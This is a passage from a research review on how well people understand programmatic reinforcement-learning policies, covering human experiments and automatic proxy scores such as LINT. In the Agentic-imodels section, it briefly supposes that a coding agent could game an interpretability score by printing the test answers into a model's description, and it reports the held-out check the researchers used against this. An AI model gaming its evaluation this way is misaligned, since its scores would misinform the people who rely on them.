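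Another of its rule-based players picks any legal move at random. Anyone who read its very simple program would understand the policy completely but still couldn't predict its next move better than chance. For policies that act partly at random, a prediction test should therefore have people estimate how likely each action is, rather than guess single moves.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) also used Hanabi, to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. Each of the 94 participants played two rounds with a person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a neural one. Like the first Hanabi study, it is about how people perceive partners whose rules they haven't read.

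### Why the scores can't be compared with code-reading scores

These accuracies allow a quick comparison with those from the tracing experiments. In the maze experiment, 86% of people given the one-sentence explanation made two correct predictions. In Slack and colleagues' worksheet experiment, 64% of people given a decision tree answered two questions correctly. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time in either experiment. After correcting for guessing, the sentence gives 81% of the possible improvement over chance and the tree gives 52%.

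On those figures, people given a short remark about a neural policy predicted it better than people with a complete decision tree on the screen predicted the tree. But the maze was an easier task, and correcting for guessing doesn't remove that difference. Maze participants needed to learn only which colour to avoid, while readers of a tree might have to follow ten numerical tests. Even without an explanation, maze participants made 40% of the possible improvement, against 15% for people who calculated a network's output by hand.

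The tests also differ in what people can consult. A person tracing a tree has the whole rule in view, while participants in the StarCraft and tank experiments had to predict a new decision from what they remembered of earlier ones. Tambwekar and Gombolay's driving study comes closest to linking the two kinds of test. It tested people on video clips before and after they received the rules, but it had no control group without the rules.

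A direct comparison would have to use a single policy. The easiest way is to write it as a program, show everyone the same behaviour, and give only one group the code. The others can't tell from a video whether a program or a network is choosing the actions. This tests whether reading the code helps more than watching alone, although policies simple enough to print may also be unusually easy to predict by watching.

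To cover policies that only a network can produce, researchers could give the code group a code copy distilled from the network and score everyone against the original network. They should also report accuracy separately for states where the copy and the network agree, to show how many of the code group's mistakes come from the copy and how many from difficulty reading it.

Three groups would be enough for the main question: one that only watches the video, one that also gets the best available explanation, and one that also gets the code. All groups would need the same test states and answer options. Some states should resemble those in the video and others should be new, because people who watch can repeat what they saw, while people who read the code can work out cases they haven't seen.

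The groups should differ only in the explanations they receive, but in *CausalXRL* (2026) they also differed in access to earlier game states. In its prediction task, set in a strategy game with eight possible answers, the control group could look back at those states, while the group with causal explanations could not. A difference in accuracy could therefore come from the explanations or from not being able to look back, and the two effects could also cancel out.

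Reward bars and programs are difficult to test in the same way. Reward bars for the current decision reveal the answer, so researchers have to withhold them until after the prediction, as Anderson and colleagues did. A program contains the answer too, but the reader has to work it out. Testing the code group first from memory and then with the program in view would separate what people had learned about the policy from what they could look up.

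## Experiments in which people edit, learn from or check a program

People usually read a controller to do more than predict its next action. They may want to fix it, learn its strategy or check whether it could ever do something dangerous. A few researchers have tested people on these tasks directly.

### Repairing a program in a few edits

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, had people repair programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a walled grid, picking up and putting down markers. The programs came from the researchers' method, LEAPS. LEAPS trains a neural network on 35,000 random programs to represent each as a point in a numerical space, so that programs at nearby points behave alike. It then searches the space for a program that earns a high reward. Unlike decision trees, these programs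 can contain loops.

The three participants had programming experience but didn't know the language or the tasks. Each had 30 minutes per program to learn the language, work out what the program did, and improve it. The researchers picked three tasks that LEAPS had not fully solved and, for each task, used the program with the median reward from five runs.

One edit meant adding, removing or changing a single statement, such as a move or a loop. Participants first tried to improve the program with up to five edits, then tried again with up to three. The screen showed an animation of the robot running the current version, the reward it earned, and the participant's best reward so far. The average rewards, out of 1, were:

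| Task | Original program | Up to three edits | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top up the markers in the bottom row | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Put a marker in each of the four corners | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Pick up a marker from every square | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Trivedi and colleagues report that reward improved by an average of 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. Each figure is the average of the percentage improvements on three tasks, and the corner task raises both averages the most because its initial reward was so low. With three edits, its reward rose by 200%, compared with 10.5% and 80.9% for the other two tasks. The average reward across the three tasks rose from 0.53 to 0.85 with three edits (61%) and to 0.94 with five (78%).

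Participants made the three-edit attempt second, when they already knew the program and had probably found a repair that worked. The 97.1% therefore doesn't measure how well a newcomer could do with three edits.

With so few participants, individual results can be worked out from the reported averages and standard deviations. Rewards on the corner task go up in steps of 0.25, one for each corner. With three edits, the average was 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.35, which is only possible if the three rewards were 1, 1 and 0.25. So two people solved the task and the third achieved nothing. With five edits, two solved it and the third filled three corners.

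### What one repair required

The original corner program, with repeated statements grouped together, was:

```
turn right, twice
move
turn right, about 30 times
put marker
turn right, twice
```

Four right turns bring the robot back to where it was facing, so almost all of these turns do nothing. The program puts a marker in one corner and stops. One participant turned it into this, which earned the full reward:

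```
turn right, twice
move
turn right, about 30 times
repeat 4 times:
    repeat 9 times:
        move
    put marker
    turn right
turn right
```

The participant replaced one of the turns with the outer loop, then added the inner loop and a move. The grid has ten open squares on each side, so nine moves take the robot from one corner to the next.

This neat repair took little understanding of the original program. The participant kept nearly all the pointless turns and wrote a small new program after them. To do that, they needed to know only where the robot stood after those turns and which way it faced, and the animation showed both.

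The repair also fails on other grids, such as the 100-by-100 grids on which Trivedi and colleagues had tested LEAPS programs. There, the repaired program would walk nine squares and put a marker in the wrong place, which reduces the reward to zero. The original would still earn 0.25 if the robot started beside a corner. Replacing "repeat 9 times" with "while the way ahead is clear, move" would have taken the same number of edits and worked on a grid of any size. The participant had no reason to do this, because the reward on the screen came from the small grid. But the example shows that an edit can raise the reward while making the program work in fewer situations.

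### Controls the editing experiment lacked

Trivedi and colleagues argue that their results show people can diagnose and improve their programs, "a property which DRL methods lack" (DRL is deep reinforcement learning, which produces neural policies). But their experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from reading the code.

The simplest control would be a computer that makes random edits and keeps the best result. It would probably do badly on the corner task, because random edits would seldom produce the right pair of nested loops. A program of about 35 statements for a robot with five actions has roughly 350 possible single edits, even without counting loops, and so more than seven million combinations of three. Random edits might do better on the bottom-row task, where the program already scored 0.86.

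A more informative control would be a group of programmers who see the animation and the reward but not the original code, and can only add statements to the end of that code. On the corner task, they might write much the same loops as the editors. A second group could write a program from scratch in the same 30 minutes. If this second group did as well as the editors, the machine-written program would have contributed little.

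Someone editing code can test a change almost at once, whereas a group repairing a network would have to retrain it and wait for the result. This quick feedback is an advantage of code even when the editor doesn't fully understand the program.

As a rough comparison, the unedited networks in the same paper averaged 0.32 on the bottom-row task and 0.29 on the corner task, well below the repaired programs. But they averaged 0.90 on the task of picking up every marker, about the same as the programs after five human edits.

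### Learning from a program

Another test of whether people understand a program is whether reading it makes them better at the task. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, built this idea into three standards for machine learning in 1988. A weak learner improves its predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. An ultra-strong learner must also teach those rules to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the data.

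Most claims that programmatic policies are interpretable are based on the program's readable form, which is Michie's second standard. His third standard requires an experiment with people, and its baseline is hard to beat because the comparison group learns from examples.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, set out to test a system against the third standard. They worked in inductive logic programming, a field in which a computer learns logical rules from examples. They defined a program's comprehensibility as people's average accuracy on questions about it after studying it briefly. One of their sample programs has two rules:

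- p(X, Y) is true if, for some Z, p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y) are both true.
- p1(X, Y) is true if X is the father or the mother of Y.

The program also includes the facts that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. A reader who is asked whether p(john, harry) is true can work out that it is by substituting the names one at a time, without noticing that "p" means "grandparent" and "p1" means "parent".

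The researchers' first experiment tested how such invented helper concepts affect readers. Comprehension depended on how complex the program was and whether it contained anonymous names like "p1". This supports the earlier suspicion that names such as "feature 13" make a policy harder to understand.

In the second experiment, participants couldn't learn a relationship between objects from examples alone, but could apply it correctly once they had a definition from a learning system called Metagol. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. However, the experiment tested classification, not a policy that has to choose a series of actions.

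### Explanations that helped and explanations that harmed

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, came closer to control by teaching people a learned strategy for a game. They measured the effect of the explanations as a difference between two groups:

effect = accuracy of people given explanations - accuracy of people who learned from examples alone

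A positive effect means the explanations helped, and a negative one means they did harm.

Their program had learned to win noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) from three rules. The rules use the idea of a "pair", which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of your pairs.
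- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you one pair. After your opponent blocks it, you must be able to use the two-move rule.

Three early trials, with undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online volunteers, found no consistent effect. The researchers think that many adults already knew noughts and crosses too well to improve and that the children had too much to take in. They therefore disguised it as the Island Game. Players win by controlling all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource, and these combinations correspond exactly to the winning lines in noughts and crosses.

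Participants chose moves in 15 positions, five for each rule. During training, they picked between two moves in further positions and then learned which was right. One group also received text and pictures that explained the right and wrong moves in terms of pairs. Everyone then chose moves in 15 more positions, which were rotated or reflected versions of the first 15.

The main analysis covered 58 online volunteers who had scored close to the average at the start, with 29 in each group. The results differed by rule:

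| Rule | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | No significant benefit |
| Win in two moves | Better than learning from examples (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Performance fell (p = 0.005) |

The evidence of harm is a little unclear. The p-value of 0.005 is given for the claim that the group did worse after the explanations than before, but in the paper's summary, the claim is that it did worse than the other group. Only the second comparison matches the paper's definition of harm. The evidence of a benefit for the two-move rule is modest, because a p-value of 0.028 would not be significant after correcting for three tests. A smaller study with students found no significant effect, but only nine students qualified for the main analysis, and dropouts had left two of them in the group without explanations.

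Participants read explanations in which the learned rules had been translated into English and pictures, with some manual adjustment, so they never read code. But the experiment tested whether people could carry out a learned policy themselves, which is stricter than asking whether it looks readable.

### The reader's mental workload

Ai and colleagues explain these results with what they call a "cognitive window". An explanation must be simple enough to learn, and using it must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it.

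They measure the difficulty of learning by the number of possible programs that a learner might have to consider. For a program with *n* rules, this is:

size = m^n × p^(n(1 + j))

Here *m* is the number of templates that a rule can follow, *p* is the number of basic concepts, and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game, *m* = 4, *p* = 2 and *j* = 2. A program with two rules gives 4² × 2⁶ = 1,024 possibilities, one with four gives about a million, and one with seven gives about 34 billion.

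Ai and colleagues estimated from people's written descriptions of their strategies that the online volunteers could handle at most two rules and the students four. The three-move strategy has seven rules when written out in full, which exceeds both estimates.

The effort of using a rule is measured by the number of symbols a computer handles when it runs the rule. For example, a noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, and finding one legal move takes 34. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because anyone who knows the game already looks for a move that completes a line. The rule for winning in two moves saves effort because counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply.

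This account fits the three results, but it isn't an independent prediction of them, because the limits of two and four rules came from people in the same experiment. Three rules are also too few to separate length from other kinds of difficulty. People also had to remember the three-move strategy, which might have helped them if they could have kept it in view.

If the account is right, a programmatic policy can be readable and still be a poor way to teach someone. Experienced operators would gain nothing from a rule they already follow, and a long rule they half remember could mislead them. Breaking the policy into named parts and teaching them one at a time might help, as Ai and colleagues suggest.

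Their volunteers also found the strategies hard to put into words. They described the two-move rule well in 2 of 37 answers when they had explanations and 1 of 33 when they didn't, so the explanations barely helped them. The students did better, with 9 of 23 good descriptions when they had explanations and 1 of 9 when they didn't. Nobody described the three-move rule well, yet about half of the volunteers' moves on those questions were correct. The researchers had favoured moves that people got wrong or hesitated over, so overall accuracy was probably higher. Many people could evidently find a winning move without being able to state the strategy.

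### Longer explanations from language models

In a later trial, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*) used explanations written by language models to teach people a strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. The strategy is also a policy, because it determines the next test from the faults that are still possible.

The best test splits the remaining possibilities in half. With eight equally likely faults, a test that separates four from four provides one bit of information, while a test that separates one from seven provides 0.54 bits. The researchers scored each choice by how much information it provided relative to the best test available. Participants trained on circuits and then answered 15 questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

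One group learned from examples alone, another also received language-model explanations of the learned programs, and a third received short explanations written by an expert. People given the language-model explanations did no better than those who learned from examples alone. The expert's explanations helped people who started with higher scores. Ai, Langer and colleagues call the results exploratory. Current language models might write better explanations than the 2025 models did.

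The way the researchers chose the explanations may have been part of the problem. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, first rated a large number of candidates. They rated the longer explanations higher than the compact templates that had helped people in earlier experiments. Human experts then checked the top-rated quarter for errors. Apparently, even an accurate and highly rated explanation can contain more than a learner can use.

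### Checking whether a rule guarantees success

An engineer who has to approve a controller needs to know whether it will behave acceptably in every relevant case. In the closest experiment to this task, *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can tell if a formal specification, meaning requirements written in logic, guarantees that a robot will succeed. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "always avoid this square between steps 0 and 20" or "eventually reach that one between steps 10 and 30".

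A policy selects an action in each state, while a specification only rules out some behaviour. Many plans may satisfy a specification, and a separate algorithm chooses one. A reader therefore has to consider every plan that the specification allows.

Suppose a robot starts at home and must fetch a flag and bring it back. A specification requires it to be at the flag at some point between steps 0 and 20, and at home at some point between steps 10 and 30. The robot can satisfy this by fetching the flag and returning, but also by waiting at home until step 10, reaching the flag by step 20 and staying there. The second plan never brings the flag home, so the specification is invalid.

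The experiment used a similar game of capture the flag on a grid. The 62 participants included members of the public and researchers in formal methods, the field that studies such specifications. After instructions and practice questions, each person judged 30 pairs of a starting position and a specification. They chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid because every plan that satisfies it wins.
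- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because a plan could satisfy it and still lose.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, and always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. The participants didn't know that half were valid, but the comparison shows how little the specifications helped them.

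People usually judged valid specifications correctly, but when a specification allowed the robot's team to lose, they usually made the dangerous mistake of approving it. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it, which would lead them to approve the specification in the flag example.

### Formats, expertise and confidence

The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and the format had no significant effect on accuracy. The 62 participants gave 1,860 answers, so a large difference would probably have shown up. They preferred the text, much as people did in Tambwekar and Gombolay's driving experiment. Translating the symbols removes one obstacle, but the reader still has to think through all the possible plans.

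People who were more familiar with formal methods did better, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.279, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The 13 people who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident in their correct answers, but the difference was too small to be useful.

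Longer or more deeply nested specifications did not lead to significantly more mistakes, though Siu and colleagues noticed a slight trend towards more mistakes on the complicated ones. All the specifications were fairly short, with between 17 and 49 symbols, and real robots would need longer ones.

The researchers also looked for evidence behind other claims that such logic is interpretable. They found 25 relevant papers from 2012 to 2022, and none had tested its specifications on anyone but its authors. Earlier experiments had studied only people with some training. In one, students of the specification language Z were right about the meaning of symbols 89% of the time but about incomplete operations only 63% of the time, so knowing the notation didn't guarantee that they understood what a specification implied.

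These findings apply only partly to programmatic policies. Siu and colleagues' participants had to consider many sequences of actions starting from one position. If a policy involves no chance and the robot's surroundings are predictable, each starting position leads to a single sequence, which a reader can trace. But a person who wants to approve a policy for every starting position, or for surroundings that can change in several ways, also has to consider many sequences.

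### Succeeding at one task and failing at another

A reader can have one of these abilities without the others, as the repaired corner program shows. Tracing it is easy because it repeats the same few actions, and repairing it took three edits. But to see that it fails on a larger grid, a reader has to ask why the loop runs nine times and what would happen if the walls were further apart.

Experiments on specifications also suggest that tracing one case is easier than judging all of them. Siu and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people decided whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula in a related logic. Those people were more accurate than the people in Siu and colleagues' own experiment, who had to consider every possible sequence. But they also had training in logic and chose between two answers instead of three, which could also explain the difference. In both studies,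 people found it harder to recognise a mismatch than a match.

The people who edited programs could run each attempt and see whether it worked, but the people who checked specifications had no such help in the main test, so these results don't show that editing is easy and checking is hard. The checkers might have done much better with a tool that searched for a losing plan and played it as an animation. Siu and colleagues suggest showing examples alongside a specification. The editors might have struggled if they had to submit a repair without running it. That version would test how well they understood the code, whereas the original experiment tested what they could achieve with the code and a simulator together.

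## Automatic scores used in place of participants

Experiments with people can cover only a handful of policies, so they can't be used to evaluate every program in a search that compares thousands. Studies of programmatic policies are especially expensive because, as Bashir and colleagues point out, participants must understand both programming and the task the policy performs. Researchers therefore use proxy scores, which they compute without participants and treat as a stand-in for human comprehension.

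### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

Bashir and colleagues built their score, LINT, on the idea that a readable program should survive translation into plain prose and back. The procedure uses a language model in three roles:

1. The explainer receives the program and a description of its programming language. It writes an explanation for someone who wants to learn about the program. Its instructions forbid jargon and line-by-line description but allow numbers.
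2. The verifier checks the explanation for jargon and for keywords of the programming language. If it finds any, the explainer writes another explanation.
3. The reconstructor receives the explanation and the language description, but not the program, and writes a new program.

The score is the average similarity in behaviour between the originals and their reconstructions:

LINT = (1/n) × the sum of B(π, π′) over all n programs

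Here π is an original program, π′ is its reconstruction, and B is a similarity between 0 and 1. Language models give different answers each time, so the reconstructor makes five attempts from each explanation and only the best one counts.

The ban on line-by-line description stops the explainer from dictating the layout and every weight of a neural network, which would let the reconstructor rebuild the network even though no person would understand it. The ban probably doesn't close this loophole for small policies. An explainer could describe the three sums of the linear MountainCar policy in everyday words, quote the constants and get a perfect score, but the reader would still have to solve for the thresholds.

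Bashir and colleagues tested LINT partly on policies for MicroRTS, a two-player strategy game in which players collect resources, construct buildings and train units to fight. They compared each policy with its reconstruction in three ways:

- The action measure is the share of states in which both choose the same action.
- The outcome measure is the share of ten opponents against which both get the same result (a win, draw or loss).
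- The feature measure compares how many units and buildings of each type they produce and how many resources they collect. It measures difference, so 0 means identical.

Each measure can mislead when used alone. Most actions in the game involve workers collecting resources, so two very different strategies can agree on most actions. Outcomes are little help in comparing policies if the opponents are so weak or so strong that almost any policy would get the same result. The feature measure doesn't include what units do after they are created.

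### Obfuscated code as the test of the score

To validate LINT, Bashir and colleagues checked whether it gave lower scores to programs deliberately made hard to read. They began with ten short C programs for tasks such as sorting and computing factorials. The hard versions were winners of the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, where programmers compete to write baffling code that works. GPT-4, which played all three roles, rebuilt every ordinary program, for a score of 1.0, and none of the contest entries, for a score of 0.0.

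The MicroRTS test was less extreme. It used 20 policies that a search algorithm wrote in a small language made for the game, and 10 that people wrote in Java. The researchers made each policy harder to read by adding lines that don't affect its behaviour. They added 10 or 23 lines to the machine-written policies and 38 or 71 to the human-written ones.

| Policies | Measure | Original | Fewer useless lines | More useless lines |
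|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | Action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Machine-written | Outcome | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| Machine-written | Feature (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.272 | 0.418 |
| Human-written | Action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Human-written | Outcome | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Human-written | Feature (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

All three measures worsened as the number of useless lines grew. The action figures need a correction like the one for guessing, because even a different policy picked at random from the same 20 agreed with the original on 73.3% of actions. Relative to that baseline, the reconstructions achieved 79% of the possible improvement for the original programs, 50% for programs with 10 useless lines and none for those with 23.

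LINT clearly responds to useless code, but counting lines would also have put the three versions of every policy in the right order, so the test can't show that LINT is better than a line count. The test also involved no human readers. Bashir and colleagues assume that people find the obfuscated programs harder to understand, which is surely true of the contest entries. Researchers usually need to compare two ordinary programs, or a tree with a weighted sum, and the validation included no such comparison.

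The human-written policies may have scored higher because people write clearer code than a search algorithm does, or because GPT-4 had probably seen far more Java than code in the game's own language.

A printed example shows that a faulty explanation can still lead to a good reconstruction. One instruction in the original program makes units attack any enemy within range. The explanation describes these units as idle guards, yet the reconstructed program contains the attack instruction, perhaps because the reconstructor could consult the language description. The explanation also doesn't make clear that training workers comes first. The new program lacks that priority but behaves the same, because early in the game the player can't yet afford or produce anything else. A person who learned the policy from this explanation could be wrong on both points.

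Hu and colleagues suggest checking a language model's explanation of one of their scheduling programs against the program. The explanation should mention only concepts that appear in the program and agree with it on whether each weight is positive or negative. Adding a similar check to LINT would catch some errors that the behaviour measures miss.

### When language models read better than people

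A LINT score depends on the language model that reads the program as well as on the program itself. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner, and less knowledge of an unusual programming language than a specialist. The score would be too high if the intended readers were those beginners, and too low if they were those specialists.

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024) uses nearly the same loop to grade the language model instead of the code. The model describes code in words and then rebuilds it from the description. A poor reconstruction can mean that the code was unclear or that the model was weak, so researchers can use the loop to compare programs only if they keep the model fixed.

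LINT scores should rise for every program as language models improve. A strong enough model might rebuild even the contest entries, which would then get a perfect interpretability score although they were no easier for people to understand. Scores from GPT-4 are therefore not comparable with scores from a current model. A very strong model would also be less useful for ranking programs, because nearly all of them would score close to 1.

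Language models still make mistakes with code. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) describes tests in which models work out a program's output from its input and then try to recover the input from the output. The models were inconsistent even with fine-tuning and advanced prompts. But a model that makes mistakes is a good substitute for a person only if both have trouble with the same programs.

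*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes no claim about people and measures how well a language model can read a statistical model. GPT-4o reads a text description of the fitted model and answers questions about it, such as what it predicts for a given input, which input matters most, or what input would produce a given output. The score is the share of questions GPT-4o answers correctly. The researchers used 43 of the 200 questions during development and held back the other 157.

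Their results suggest that different things are easy for language models and for people. An ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 and a tree with eight leaves 0.66. In the worksheet experiment, people did much better with trees than with logistic regressions, which require similar arithmetic to a linear regression. The two sets of questions differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But long decimals are a much smaller obstacle for a language model than for an online volunteer, so a score based on a language model may make weighted sums look easier than people find them.

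Singh and colleagues also use their score as a target, which Bashir and colleagues warn against doing with LINT. In their system, a coding agent keeps rewriting a type of statistical model to improve both its predictions and its score. The agent could raise the score without making the model clearer, for example by printing the answers to the test questions in the description. The researchers told the agent not to do this and used the 157 held-back questions to check. One of the resulting models scored 0.71 on these and predicted almost as well as the best opaque model, which scored 0.17. The gain therefore carries over to new questions when a language model answers them, but the check does not show whether people understand the model better.

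Another kind of substitute reader learns from examples. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes training one network to predict a model's outputs with explanations and another to predict them without. The difference in their performance shows how much the explanations help. This baseline is useful, but the substitute has the same architecture as the model it predicts, so it may benefit from information that would mean nothing to a person.

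### Running time and file size

Kohler and colleagues avoid language models, partly because querying one about thousands of policies is slow. Instead, they measure the time a computer takes to choose one action and the policy's size in bytes. They use time as a proxy for the work of finding a single action by hand, and size as a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy. These correspond to Lipton's two meanings of simulatability.

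Software libraries can distort both numbers, because a library may carry out a network's multiplications as one fast array operation, while a tree runs one test at a time. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into plain Python that writes out every multiplication, addition and comparison in sequence, as in the three lines of the MountainCar policy. They then time the programs on the same processors over 100 runs of the task. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same values even when one had many more parameters than another.

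They applied this to roughly 40,000 policies distilled from existing networks. About 35,000 were for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The policies included weighted sums, small networks, ordinary decision trees, and "oblique" trees, whose tests compare weighted sums with a threshold. Looking at each policy for one minute would take a person about 667 hours.

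Trees were more interpretable than networks when scored by running time, but networks could be more interpretable than trees with a similar number of parameters when scored by size. The rankings differ because the computer follows only one path through a tree to reach an action, while the file contains every test. A network uses all its weights for every action. Python's layout probably adds to the tree's size as well, since each test needs its own "if" line, indented further at each level, while a weight adds only one term to a sum.

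Kohler and colleagues say this pattern supports their method because it agrees with earlier work on people. The studies they cite found trees easier to understand than equations, but these mostly concerned classifiers, for example in medicine or protein research. For the idea that a small network can be easier to understand than a deep tree, they cite Lipton's essay, which makes an argument but reports no experiment. The agreement is also easy to achieve, because when two measures rank trees and networks in opposite orders, one of them will match whichever people find easier.

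As a further check, they compared their measures with the time software needs to prove that a network never takes certain actions in certain states. Smaller and faster networks took much less time to verify. This result is useful to engineers who want such proofs, but the check only compares one automatic score with another.

A change that makes a program easier to read can also increase its size in bytes. Suppose someone replaces `s[0]` and `s[1]` in the MountainCar policy with `position` and `velocity`. Each of the six look-ups grows by four characters, so the source code becomes 24 bytes longer and, by this measure, less interpretable. Adding comments would have the same effect.

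Unfolding also removes loops, which let some programs describe a lot of behaviour briefly. The five-line nested loop in the repaired Karel program would unfold into 44 separate statements. Kohler and colleagues note that if the length of a loop depends on the state, the size of the unfolded program changes from one step to the next.

### Counting leaves

Ringer and Tokic prefer the number of leaves in a decision tree as a proxy because it doesn't depend on names or layout. They tested three ways to reduce it. One limits the tree's depth, and another removes tests where nearly all the examples already have the same action. The third runs the policy, counts how often it visits each part of the tree, and removes the least-visited parts in batches. If removing a batch lowers the reward too much, the algorithm splits the batch in half and tries each half separately. After each change, a clean-up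 step merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour.

On a task where the policy lands a spacecraft, the third method reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4. A version with 116 leaves averaged only 137.9, so the reward did not fall steadily as the tree shrank. Rewards also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 90 to 165 for these trees.

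A tree with 32 leaves is clearly easier to read than one with 1,024, but smaller differences in size may not matter much. In the maze experiment with Alice, people predicted what the character would do about as accurately from complete trees with nine or ten leaves as from trees with four or five. In the worksheet experiment, people made more mistakes on longer paths. When people look up a single action, the length of the path may therefore matter more than the total number of leaves.

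Leaf counts also don't reflect the content of each test. A test that compares a position with 0.25 counts the same as one that compares a weighted sum of five quantities with zero. Ringer and Tokic accept that people might find a larger tree more readable than a smaller one if its attributes are clearer. Researchers also can't use leaf counts to compare a tree with a network or a linear policy, which have no leaves.

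Removing rarely visited branches could also make the tree more dangerous to use, even though a smaller tree is easier to read. These branches may handle unusual situations, such as a sensor reading that occurs once in a thousand runs. The algorithm checks the average reward, so it could delete a branch that prevents a rare accident.

### Code metrics tested on programmers

Software engineers have tried for decades to measure automatically how hard code is to understand. Unlike researchers who work on policies, they have repeatedly tested their metrics on people. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) examined the largest set, with 121 metrics. Most measured the code itself, such as its number of lines, loops or parameters, while others measured its documentation or the programmer's experience.

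The 63 participants were mainly bachelor's students, but 13 were professional developers. Each received up to eight Java methods from a set of 50 and could look up anything they needed online. When participants said they understood a method, the researchers hid it and asked three questions about it. The experiment produced 444 evaluations.

No metric came close to predicting the results. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 73 metrics, and 51 of these had correlations weaker than 0.1, in either direction, with every measure of understanding. The strongest correlation with correct answers was -0.16, for a metric of how closely related the vocabulary in different parts of the code is. Contrary to what one would expect, code with more closely related vocabulary had slightly fewer correct answers. This is a Kendall correlation, which compares how two rankings order each pair of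 items. Ignoring ties, a value of -0.16 means that the rankings agree on 42% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

More data made the metrics look worse. Ten metrics correlated weakly with reading time in an earlier version of the study with 324 evaluations, but only one did with 444. Combining metrics helped somewhat. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with correct answers, though its typical error was about one answer out of three.

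One reason for the failure is that results varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person, and no score computed from code alone can capture differences between readers. The researchers also interviewed five developers, and the only factor all five mentioned was the quality of names, which neither leaf counts nor running times measure.

Cognitive Complexity, a metric that the company SonarSource introduced in 2017, has done better. It adds a point for each "if", loop or other break in the flow of a program, and extra points when one of these sits inside another. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) combined data from ten earlier experiments, covering 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations. About half of the evaluations were readability ratings from a single experiment.

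| Measure of understanding | Experiments | Combined correlation | Sign if the metric works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 0.54 | Positive |
| Correct answers | 6 | -0.13 | Negative |
| Ratings of how easy the code is | 4 | -0.29 | Negative |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 0.40 | Positive |
| Brain activity | 1 | 0.00 | Negative |

People thus took longer on complex code and rated it worse, but complexity had little relation to how many questions they answered correctly. In individual experiments, its correlation with correct answers ranged from -0.52 to 0.57. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people make up for difficult code by spending more time on it. Similarly, in the worksheet experiment, people took longer on every model when the operation count was higher, but made more mistakes only on trees.

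The contrast with the results of Scalabrino and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged all readers of each piece of code before calculating correlations, which removes most of the differences between people. They also converted Kendall correlations to Pearson correlations, which gives larger numbers. By the usual conversion, a Pearson correlation of 0.54 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.36.

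Cognitive Complexity would also be a poor guide to learned policies. The linear MountainCar policy has two "if" statements, neither nested in the other, so it scores 2. A full tree with three levels of tests, like the driving policy in the four-format experiment, scores at least 17 (one test at 1 point, two at 2 and four at 3). A neural network written as arithmetic and calls to a built-in max function might score 0. The metric was designed for code that people write, which rarely contains long weighted sums.

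### Choosing between two programs

Models may be better at predicting which of two programs people will find easier to understand than at predicting how well people will understand a single program. *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) trained models of both kinds on about 12,500 human measurements of 150 pieces of Java code.

The researchers compared each model with a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common answer. Models that scored each piece of code separately beat their baselines by at most 33.4% on average, and often did worse. Models that compared two pieces of code beat theirs by an average of up to 137.8% for the average reader and up to 74.7% for individual programmers. These percentages are relative to the baseline's score, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.71 is an improvement of about 137%. They don't mean that the comparisons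 were nearly always right. The study also used ordinary Java code rather than learned policies.

This supports using a proxy to screen candidates of the same type. If two trees earn the same reward and one has far fewer leaves, it is sensible to choose the smaller one. Developers can also use a proxy to reduce thousands of policies to a few dozen worth showing to people, or to notice that a new version of their search method produces longer programs. A wrong choice here does little harm, and a later test with people can correct it.

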